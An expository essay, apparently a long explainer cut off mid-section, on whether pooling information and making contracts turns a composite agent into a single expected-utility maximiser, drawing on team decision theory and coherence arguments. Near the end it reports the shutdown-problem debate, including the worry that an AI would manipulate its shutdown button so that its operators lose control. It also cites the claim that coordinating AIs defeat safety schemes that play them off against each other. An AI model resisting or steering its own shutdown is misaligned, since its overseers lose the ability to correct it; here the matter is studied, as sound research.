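# How sharing information among its parts can turn a composite agent into a coherent one

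## Composite agents, coherence and the argument from shared information

A composite agent is a system whose behaviour results from several parts acting together. A part, or subagent, is a component that one can sensibly describe as having its own information and aims. A company, for example, sets prices and enters markets, and people readily talk about what it wants, yet it consists of departments that know different things and pursue different targets. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, finds the same nesting in states and their citizens, and suggests that a single AI model may have a similar structure, with one part that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness.

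A more concrete AI case is software in which one AI agent hands parts of a task to others. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of such a system, describes subagents that each have their own standing instructions, tools and context window (the text a language model can take into account at one time). One subagent has no access to what another has read unless something passes it on.

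*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test, under which a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper applies this test to the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic tries to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither maximises the reward itself, since the critic aims only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ones. But the pair behaves like a single agent pursuing reward, which shows that a whole can have an aim that none of its parts has.

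### What coherence means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard vocabulary for describing a single agent, starting from its preferences between options. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, the agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function, which gives every option a number so that better options get higher numbers.

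Numbers that only rank options are not enough for judging risks, because they do not show how much better one option is than another. Lotteries can be used to measure this. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability is the lottery's expected utility. The scale is arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4), so the utilities of two different people do not share a common unit. The same problem arises when adding the utilities of two parts of a composite agent.

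A system is coherent if it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function under one set of beliefs. The function need not be written down inside the system, which makes the definition rather easy to satisfy. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so they call something a non-trivial agent only if it also acts differently when its circumstances differ.

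The usual objection to incoherence is that it leaves an agent worse off. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner holds a mushroom slice, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. The diner now has the same slice as before and one penny less. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice) does strictly better.

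Preferences can also have gaps, which matter more for composite agents than circular preferences do. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous vote. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it has. Its preferences are incomplete because they leave the two pizzas unranked. The committee isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

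Treating every gap as a tie does not work either. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a later example in which two people both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with each. If the gaps were ties, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni. But both people prefer pepperoni, so no utility function fits the pair's preferences.

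The last term is private information, which is something one part knows, about the world or about its own aims, that the others cannot check. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, shows how it can lead rational parties into wasteful conflict. Suppose Country A does not know how hard Country B would fight. If A thinks B is likely enough to give way, attacking is a reasonable gamble, but it sometimes ends in a war that both would have given something up to avoid.

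### Two failings that look alike

Suppose a company's sales staff learn that its largest customer is about to cancel an order, but nobody tells the factory, which keeps building it. Everyone involved wants the company to make money, but the company acts contrary to information that one of its parts has.

Now suppose that everyone in the company knows everything the others know, but the sales staff earn commission on each order and the factory manager earns a bonus for avoiding overtime. The company promises fast delivery and delivers late, month after month. A memo would not help, because everyone already has the information it would contain.

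From outside, both companies seem to be working against themselves, but they fail different parts of the definition of coherence. The company that builds the cancelled order lacks a single set of beliefs, and the company that keeps delivering late lacks a single utility function. Sharing the missing fact fixes the first problem, but the second requires a bargain or someone with the power to overrule one side. The two problems often make each other worse. Conflicting aims may keep the factory ignorant, for example, if the sales staff don't mention the cancellation because the order still counts towards their quarterly target.

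### Three things that parts can share

Information integration is any arrangement that makes what one part of a composite agent knows, wants or does available to the other parts. The result depends heavily on which information they share.

The parts of a composite agent can share observations of the world. For example, a team of AI subagents might keep a common file where each writes down what it has read, so that any of them can act on everything the team knows. This directly fixes the problem of the factory that builds a cancelled order.

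Subagents can also share their aims and procedures. One that can read another's instructions or program can work out what the other would do, even in situations that have not come up yet. This ability to inspect one another's decision procedures is called mutual transparency.

The parts can also share a record of conduct, such as a log of who did what. This lets them monitor each other's past conduct, rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad. Monitoring doesn't necessarily reveal why anyone behaved as they did. Neighbours can watch each other for decades without learning each other's motives, and rival firms can study the same market data while hiding their plans.

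Internal opacity is the lack of such access between parts. It differs from opacity to outside observers, because parts might read one another easily even when the engineers who built the system can read none of them. Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness and a different subject, despite the similar name.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that sharing makes composite agents coherent runs as follows.

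1. Hidden information keeps the parts of a system from acting as one.
2. Sharing removes the parts' ignorance of the world, of one another's aims and of one another's conduct.
3. Parts without that ignorance can make and keep agreements that waste nothing.
4. A system that wastes nothing behaves like one expected-utility maximiser.
5. More capable systems share more among their parts.

Composite agents should therefore behave more and more like a single maximiser as they become more capable. An agreement "wastes nothing" if it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no part can be made better off without making another worse off.

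No single text seems to state the whole argument. The closest is *trade or merge?*, a short message by Dai (2008) to the futurist mailing list SL4. Dai observes that two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds a lasting one, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design once, and handing over all their information and assets. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. This covers most of premises 1 to 4, but for separate AIs rather than the parts of one system, and Dai does not claim that sharing grows with capability.

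### Who holds which premise

Economists have long defended a version of premise 1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, restate Friedrich Hayek's view that central planning is not feasible, even if it would be efficient, because the necessary knowledge is scattered across the economy. Clifton's account of war also supports the premise. But the premise has exceptions, because hidden information does harm only where it would have changed what another part did. In the actor-critic model, for example, the actor needs only a predicted reward from the critic, and the pair still acts as one.

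Most writers take premise 2 for granted, but Clifton asks whether parties can disclose what they know in a form that others can verify, and whether they would want to. Sometimes being able to prove what they know is enough to make parties disclose all of it. In other cases full disclosure would expose a weakness, and Clifton suggests that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what a bargain requires. Even this may fail if an agent's willingness to fight depends on too many factors for anyone to summarise. Another reason aims are harder to share than observations is that a part may gain by misstating what it wants.

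Yudkowsky is the boldest defender of premise 3. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he writes, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He is arguing against the hope of keeping AIs safe by playing them off against each other, and the AIs in his argument come to act as one by reasoning about one another's code. *Values handshakes*, an entry in an online wiki, quotes Scott Alexander on a similar idea, in which two superintelligences that trust each other merge into one that holds both sets of values in proportion to their strength. Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea within a single system, whose parts they expect to sign contracts that leave them with one utility function.

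Clifton's analysis gives good reason to doubt that removing ignorance is enough to make a composite agent coherent. It attributes waste between rational agents to private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and miscoordination. More information about the facts addresses only the first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have full information about the game but can't make a binding agreement to cooperate. Each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

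DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, therefore combine the two remedies and study agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. Such agents always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning an efficient outcome that no one gains by departing from alone. But they can still miss it, since two parties may each commit to a demand before learning of the other's, and the demands may clash. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on the word "keep", and sharing information supports the premise only if inspection or monitoring makes promises credible.

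Premise 4 has provoked the most argument. In its favour, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, the administrator's choices must be consistent with some price per life, even if nobody has that price in mind. Otherwise, the administrator could save more people by spending the same money differently.

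Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out this kind of reasoning step by step and rejects it, disputing that any theorem shows non-maximisers to be liable to pursue dominated strategies. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but do not show that advanced AI must be coherent. Wentworth used the pizza committee in 2019 to argue that a system can waste nothing and still have no utility function. The 2023 article withdraws that claim, arguing that the members could have done better by making a contract.

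Dai had also found a problem here within two months of proposing the merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) includes an example with two AIs. One gains 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gains 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the weaker prospects would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to each of those outcomes. The two AIs could get around this by tossing the coin before the merger and building a maximiser of the winner's goal, provided that the loser cannot back out.

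Dai's other example is harder to reconcile with the argument from shared information. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination because they started from different prior beliefs. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its guess and will try it. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from a try, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge. This can happen even if they share all their information, because their different priors can still lead them to different beliefs.

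Premise 5 is a forecast about technology. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, contrasts the head of Google, who can only have an incomplete picture of the company, with a central AI that learns from everything its many copies have seen. The copies would exchange internal representations directly, and the boundary between them would begin to blur. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise expect powerful AI to record local knowledge that used to be tacit and to increase the capacity to combine it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes how AI agents could form groups that function as coherent entities, much as people do in corporations.

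For these reasons, sharing should become easier, but it is not always wanted. *Building an internal agent* recommends subagents partly because they keep the contents of long files out of the main agent's context window, and partly because several can work at once. Larger context windows would weaken the first reason but not the second.

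## Pooled observations among parts that share one goal

The factory that kept building a cancelled order had the same goal as the rest of the company, and made the mistake only because it didn't know about the cancellation. Systems like this are the simplest test of the argument from shared information, because their parts have the same goal but different observations.

Economists call such a system a team. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, studied teams as a first step towards a scientific analysis of organisations, and later wrote a book on them with Roy Radner. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Team decision theory therefore lies between the theory of how one person decides under uncertainty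 and game theory, in which the players may want different things. The requirement of common beliefs excludes cases like Dai's locked safe, where the two AIs had different priors.

In a team problem, the state of the world is random and each member observes part of it. Each member acts on its own observation, and the team receives one payoff, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. A member's decision rule gives an action for each observation it might make, and the problem is to find the combination of rules with the highest expected payoff.

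### An example with two bits

Part 1 sees a bit x and part 2 sees a bit y, where x and y are independent fair coin flips. Each part then outputs a bit. The team scores 1 if both parts output x XOR y (0 if x and y match, 1 if they differ) and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the parts cannot communicate. Whatever x is, y is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so any output part 1 chooses is right half the time. The team scores only when part 1 is right, so no strategy can average more than 1/2. The parts can reach 1/2 by agreeing in advance to always output 0, which wins whenever the bits match.

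The team's average score depends on which rules the parts agree on in advance. Each part can always output 0, always output 1, copy its bit, or reverse its bit, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. The team averages 1/2 if both parts always output the same fixed value, and 0 if they always output different fixed values. The other twelve pairs average 1/4.

Suppose both parts copy their bits. Each is right half the time, but they are right together only when both bits are 0. Neither part can raise that 1/4 chance alone, because every rule it could use gives 1/4 as long as the other keeps copying. Team theorists call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) recounts that Radner worked out connections between this property and being the best for the team. This pair has the property but isn't the best for the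 team. A shared goal isn't enough to get the parts from 1/4 to 1/2, because they have to change their rules together.

If each part tells the other its bit, both can work out the answer and the team scores 1 every time. A message in only one direction doesn't raise the average score, because the part that receives nothing still has to guess. The full exchange raises the average from 1/2 to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for communicating is less than 1/2.

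The parts may be able to lose less by communicating. Suppose each message reduces the team's payoff by 0.3 and silence doesn't reduce it. Always sending both bits takes away 0.6 and leaves the team with 0.4, which is worse than not communicating. But the parts could agree that silence means 0 and send a message only when a bit is 1. They would then send one message on average, leaving the team with an average of 0.7.

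Someone who knew both bits would find the silent team's behaviour odd. The team scores half the time and otherwise gives the wrong answer, even though the right one was just as easy to output. Given what this observer knows, a wish to score points cannot explain both outcomes. The observer might conclude that the team likes outputting 0, but that explanation would fail once the parts could exchange messages.

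Yet no pair of rules does better, given what each part sees. The team acts as a single agent would if it wanted points and had seen neither bit. It looks incoherent only when judged by the parts' pooled information. The half point it loses on average comes from internal opacity, since neither part knows what the other saw.

### Planning for teams that act over time

Most tasks take many steps, and what one part does now can change what the others see later. The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. The world is in one of several states, and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the partially observable version, the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state.

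*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; work dating from 2000) extends this model to several agents. Each agent receives its own observations, the agents' combined actions affect the state, and all the agents share one reward. An agent's policy specifies its action after every sequence of observations it might have had. The extended model is called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

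*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two rovers trying to meet as soon as possible on a grid. Each rover knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail, leaving it where it was. A good policy for one rover has to allow for all the delays the other may have had.

Computer scientists classify problems, such as deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward, by how fast the work grows as the description of the problem gets longer. For problems in the class P, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, which usually counts as manageable. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. Problems in PSPACE need only a manageable amount of memory but may take exponential time, which can double with every symbol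 added to the description. In NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Even one-shot team problems can be hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that linear rules are optimal when all the random quantities are normally distributed and the cost is quadratic. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general case is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

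Planning over many steps is much harder. With partial observations, planning for one agent is PSPACE-complete, and Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for a team of two or more is NEXP-complete. No method can therefore solve every such team problem in polynomial time, while experts only suspect the same for one agent. The known exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case, and a team probably needs doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, exponential time would be 2^5 = 32 computing steps, and doubly exponential time would be 2^32, or over four billion.

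A single agent can consider each possible history separately and choose the best action for it. A team member's best action also depends on what the others would do after every history they might have had. In the two-bit game, part 1 can't choose its output on seeing 0 without knowing what part 2 would output for each value of y.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor. The task is to determine whether any arrangement follows the rules for which types of tile may lie next to each other and which type goes in the corner. The floor's width is written in binary, so a short description can specify a huge floor. A width of 2^20, for instance, takes 21 digits to write and gives about a trillion squares.

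In the team version, each of two agents sees a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule, for example by putting different tiles on the same square or clashing tiles on neighbouring ones. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor, so planning for this team is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other which squares they had seen, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit.

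The difficulty remains even when the agents collectively know the entire state. Bernstein and colleagues take a two-agent problem and add a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, which has no effect. The problem is as hard as before because the third agent's knowledge never reaches the two agents that could use it.

### How free communication turns a team into one agent

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to this model. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, the agents remember everything, and all of them know the model. Sending a message never adds to the team's reward directly and may reduce it.

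Planning is still NEXP-complete when messages can have any cost, because the general problem includes teams that cannot communicate. But Pynadath and Tambe prove that if every agent can report its full observation at no cost, reporting it honestly at every step is at least as good as any other communication policy, provided that the agents then make the best use of the reports.

Their proof shows that agents who report everything they observe can imitate any other arrangement, including one in which agents keep quiet, report selectively or lie. Under full reporting, each agent knows what all the others have observed, so it can work out which messages they would have sent under the other arrangement, what it would have believed on receiving them, and what it would have done. If every agent then does that, they earn the same reward as under that arrangement. Full reporting can therefore match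 any alternative, and may do better.

The next theorem reduces the whole team to one agent, as follows.

1. Let every agent report its full observation at every step. The previous theorem guarantees that the team loses nothing by this.
2. After each round of reports, all the agents have the same information, namely the complete record of what everyone has observed so far.
3. Define a single agent in the same world. At each step it receives all the team's observations and chooses an action for every member. Its reward is the team's reward.
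4. Find the best policy for this single agent and give each team member a copy. At every step, each member looks up the combined action for the shared record and carries out its own part.

The team now does exactly what the single agent would do and earns the same reward. Conversely, any policy for the fully reporting team is a policy for the single agent. Planning for the team is therefore no harder than planning for one agent with partial observations, so it is in PSPACE. Since a team can have just one member, it is also no easier in general, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. For the two-bit team, the single agent would see both x and y and choose both outputs.

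Giving every part a copy of the same policy also prevents a kind of clash that shared observations alone would not. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Even if each has the other's exact position, they may still collide unless they share a rule for choosing between equally good plans.

Pynadath and Tambe also vary how much of the world the agents can see:

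| What the agents observe | Free messages | Costly or no messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the full state between them | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| The agents see only part of the state between them | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| No agent sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free communication makes planning easier only when agents observe different things. If every agent sees everything, or none sees anything, they have nothing to report to each other.

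The reduction strongly supports premise 1, that hidden information keeps parts from acting as one. Once the agents pool their observations, a team with a good plan behaves as a single expected-utility maximiser, with the team's reward as its utility function and the pooled observations as its evidence. But the shared goal does not come from the sharing. Pynadath and Tambe assume it by stipulating that the agents are selfless and have no private goals.

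The proof about honest reporting depends on the parts sharing one goal, because it compares policies only by the reward to the team. It does not cover sales staff who keep quiet about a cancelled order to protect their targets. The shared goal also makes premises 3 and 4 almost automatic, since agents with one utility function have no conflict to bargain over and no separate aims to combine. The reduction does not test premise 2 either, because it assumes that messages are accurate.

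### When messages have a cost

In practice, sending messages usually uses resources or carries risks. Goldman and Zilberstein mention the bandwidth messages take up, the risk of revealing something to competitors, and the work of computing what to send. In a team of language-model agents, reports also take up space in each agent's context window.

Their model allows each exchange to reveal the full state to everyone. Even so, deciding in advance when to communicate is as hard in the worst case as planning for a team that cannot communicate. This is because the penalty for sending messages may be so high that the best plan never uses them, and finding that plan means solving the problem without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the best plan is just as hard in the worst case.

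This does less damage to the argument when the penalty for sending messages is small. Consider a team that reports everything regardless of the penalty and otherwise plans as one agent. Its score is the best possible with penalty-free messages, minus its total penalty for communication. No policy can beat the penalty-free score, so the team falls short of the best plan by at most that total. As the penalty per message shrinks, sharing everything becomes nearly optimal, and the hard question of when to stay silent matters less. That fits premise 5, which predicts that more capable systems will share more. When the penalty is large, this guarantee is weak.

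Teams can also communicate too much. Pynadath and Tambe examine joint intentions theory, which requires team members to establish mutual belief at key moments, regardless of the cost of communicating. They also test STEAM, a teamwork system by Tambe that weighs this cost, and find that it still tends to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of situations.

Goldman and Zilberstein show that no language beats exchanging observations when the agents' observations together reveal the full state and every message carries the same penalty. Commitments, instructions and feedback can't raise the team's best score, though they might make a good plan easier to find. The result fails if shorter messages carry a smaller penalty. A rover might then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only its distance from a landmark.

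Some teams hardly need to communicate. Suppose the rovers must meet at their lander, neither can get in the other's way, and every move carries the same penalty. The best plan is for each to take its own quickest route, whatever has happened to the other, and finding that plan is only P-complete. Like the actor-critic pair, this case is an exception to premise 1. Planning can be more complicated with several possible meeting places, because a rover that has had bad luck on the way to one may do better to head for another, and its partner will not know it has changed course.

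### Sharing only some of the information

Many teams share only some of their information, or share it late. Cars from one company, for instance, may send each other road reports that arrive after a delay. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) divides what each agent knows into common information, which every agent has, and private information.

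A useful way to plan for such a team is to imagine a coordinator who knows only the common information. The coordinator gives each member a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation, because the right action may depend on something only that member has seen. The team then becomes a single decision-maker that chooses rules instead of actions. For the silent two-bit team, the coordinator knows nothing about either bit and picks one of the sixteen pairs of rules. In this sense even the silent team can act as one agent, and sharing would give that agent more evidence.

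Liu and Zhang give two conditions for planning of this kind to be feasible. The agents must share information in a suitable pattern, such as one in which each agent learns, one step later, what the others saw and did. Their combined observations must also be informative, meaning that any two different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agents will observe. A sensor that reports the true state some fixed fraction of the time, and a random state otherwise, meets this second condition. If only one condition holds, the problem remains PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

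When both conditions hold, Liu and Zhang's method runs in quasi-polynomial time for several standard patterns of sharing. Its running time grows a little faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial method takes about 10^30 steps, while an exponential one takes about 10^301. The method keeps only the recent part of the common information, because the older part adds little when observations are informative.

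The method's guarantee is weak for a team, though, because it only finds an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its own policy alone. In the two-bit game, both parts copying their bits is an equilibrium, but it earns only half of what the silent team could get. Liu and Zhang show that finding the best joint plan includes a step that is NP-hard even for two agents. They can still do it in quasi-polynomial time if the problem has more structure, for example if only one agent at a time affects the state and the reward is a sum of separate contributions, or if the agents form a hierarchy in which each knows everything that those below it know.

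In these results, the pattern of sharing is fixed in advance. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let the agents choose what else to share, at a cost. The problem is again PSPACE-hard in general, even with informative observations, because high costs can keep the agents from sharing enough. Quasi-polynomial methods exist for several kinds of team in which each agent already knows what the agents who influence it know, if some further conditions hold.

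One of those conditions is that agents decide what to share using only common information. They may send private observations, but those observations cannot determine whether they send anything. Otherwise the decision to send would be a signal, and Liu and colleagues prove that allowing such signals can make planning NP-hard. The condition would lower the two-bit team's average score because it forbids letting silence stand for 0. The team would have to send both bits every time or send nothing. Since each message subtracts 0.3 from its score, it would stay silent and average 0.5 instead of 0.7.

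## Contracts that give parts with different aims one utility function

Pooling observations can't help the company whose sales staff and factory manager already know the same facts but have conflicting incentives. In the extreme case, each part knows everything the others have seen and what they want, so the parts can improve matters only by making a deal. According to the argument from shared information, the right deals leave the parts acting on a single utility function.

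### A committee in which every member has a veto

Parts with different aims can act together by making only changes that nobody vetoes, as the pizza committee did. *Why Subagents?* explains why no outsider can exploit such a committee. Every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of swaps can leave any member with a pizza they like less than the original.

Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes has exactly those preferences, even if they leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a diner likes pizza with pepperoni and mushroom best and plain cheese least, but does not rank the two single toppings against each other. Let one committee member give a point for pepperoni and another give a point for mushroom. Plain cheese then scores (0, 0), the single toppings score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the full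 pizza scores (1, 1). If the committee refuses any swap that lowers either score, it will choose just as the diner does.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders make an exchange only if neither side expects to lose by it, so the market works like a committee whose members each have a veto. The market's holdings depend on which traders are rich, and rich traders won't agree to give their wealth back. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios because different traders did well in the past. No single utility function over portfolios fits both markets, though nobody can trade either of them into a sure loss.

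### How a contract fills the gaps

Being safe from exploitation is not the same as wasting nothing. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that committee members can gain by agreeing in advance to swaps that one of them would veto on the spot. Suppose Ann loves anchovy and Bill hates it, and they value three pizzas as follows:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 10 | 6 |
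| Bill | 4 | 0 | 10 |

There is a 60% chance that the restaurant delivers mushroom and offers to swap it for anchovy, and a 40% chance that it delivers anchovy and offers to swap it for pepperoni. Bill would veto the swap to anchovy and Ann would veto the swap to pepperoni, so the committee keeps whatever arrives. Ann's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and Bill's is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

Before the delivery, Ann and Bill could sign a contract that says what they will do with each pizza. If anchovy arrives, they will swap it for pepperoni. If mushroom arrives, they will roll a die and swap it for anchovy two times in three. The chance of ending up with anchovy is then 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%, as before, but the chance of mushroom falls from 60% to 20% and the chance of pepperoni rises from zero to 40%. Ann's expected utility rises to 6.4 and Bill's to 4.8.

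*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) describes the general trick. A system with a gap in its preferences crosses the gap in both directions, with probabilities chosen so that the crossings cancel out. On net, the system replaces a worse option with a better one on the same side of the gap.

Under the contract, the committee no longer has a gap. It always chooses pepperoni over anchovy, and it rolls a die to choose between anchovy and mushroom, as an indifferent agent might. A utility function that assigns 1 to pepperoni and 0 to the other two fits this behaviour. Ann and Bill could also agree to accept both swaps every time, which would give Ann 8.4 and Bill 4. Both would still do better than with vetoes, and the committee would behave as if it ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

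Ann and Bill need to share information to find these contracts, because each has to know the odds and the other's tastes. They also need a way to enforce the contracts, because if mushroom arrives and the die calls for anchovy, Bill will want his veto back. AI systems might be able to enforce such contracts by reading one another's programs.

### Whether a system can keep its gaps and waste nothing

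Thornley denies that an agent must fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid waste. *There are no coherence theorems* describes a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or taken from either one. Suppose someone offers to swap the person's egg for the album, then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. The person has no preference against either swap, but accepting both loses a dollar.

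Thornley's remedy is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up the egg, the person can keep the album or take something better than the egg, but can't take the egg minus a dollar. The person can follow this rule without ranking the egg and the album, and never has to choose against a preference as long as they know which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one.

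Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this idea with an agent that compares whole plans instead of single swaps. The agent discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan, unless a plan available earlier was strictly better. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, however many choices it faces and even when it is uncertain about their results.

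The weak point in the pizza argument is that Wentworth and Lorell's committee considers one swap at a time and keeps what it has unless everyone approves. A committee that compared whole plans would reject the plan to veto every swap, because Ann and Bill both prefer the contract with the die. But it couldn't rank that contract, which is better for Bill, against the contract to accept both swaps, which is better for Ann, so its missing preference would now be between plans instead of pizzas.

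In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the rule only "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the gradual loss of gaps in an agent's preferences as it makes more choices. Wentworth thinks Petersen's agent loses its gaps all at once, when it picks a plan, and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen replies with an example with three options, A, A+ and B. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. Offered all three, it takes A+ or B. If it takes B, an observer can't conclude that it prefers B, since it may take A+ when it next gets the same offer. Nor can the observer conclude that it is indifferent, because an indifferent agent would always take a slightly improved B over A+, and this agent might not. No complete ranking therefore predicts all its choices. Petersen also shows that an agent surprised by new options can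 lose some of the gaps in its preferences, but only up to a limit. If it can compare options only within certain kinds, the best option of each kind always remains open to it.

Another participant in the same discussion points out that an agent holding A will not simply keep it if it foresees a chance to trade A for B and then B for A+. The prospect of A+ gives the agent a reason to trade A for B, which it was supposed to lack. Petersen accepts that the agent will end up with A+ or B, but notes that neither one in particular is compulsory.

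The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to build AIs that have a gap between being shut down and staying on. Such an AI would not spend resources to press its shutdown button or to keep it from being pressed. Wentworth worries that a capable AI would find the equivalent of the pizza contract. It would cause the button to be pressed in some situations and prevent this in others, keeping the overall chance of shutdown the same while improving what happens when it stays on, so its operators would no longer control the button.

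Thornley concedes that agents that stick to a plan to avoid sure losses act as if they had completed their preferences. But completing preferences only fills gaps and never reverses an existing preference. Resisting shutdown usually uses time or energy, so an AI trained to reject any option that does worse for some shutdown times and better for none would already prefer not to resist. Critics answer that resistance may sometimes use only resources that would otherwise be wasted, such as idle computing time. Wentworth thinks the problems can probably be overcome, but adds that a new decision rule isn't enough unless the preference gaps also show up in the AI's behavior.

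Petersen's theorem shows that a single agent can waste nothing without having complete preferences, so Premise 4, that a system that wastes nothing behaves like one expected-utility maximiser, is not true of every agent. But the theorem is a weaker objection to the premise when the parts are themselves agents. Petersen distinguishes a group of subagents from a single agent whose preferences have gaps, and regards collusion between the subagents as the main obstacle to producing such gaps with a group. Ann and Bill each have complete preferences and a reason to press for a better deal, whereas a single agent with incomplete preferences has nobody inside it with such a reason.

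Members who deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to be consistent. Suppose that on Monday the committee gives Bill 1 unit of utility by a decision that takes 3 from Ann. On Tuesday it refuses to give Bill 1 unit even though Ann would lose only 1. If it had done the opposite on both days, Bill would have the same total and Ann would have 2 units more. To avoid such waste, the committee has to trade Ann's utility against Bill's at a consistent rate, as the hospital administrator needed a consistent price per life.

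### Why efficient deals maximise a weighted sum

A consistent rate of exchange amounts to a weighted sum of utilities, and the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a coherent group must use one. The theorem starts from the conditions under which an agent's choices between lotteries fit an expected-utility function. Besides completeness and transitivity, there are two:

- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
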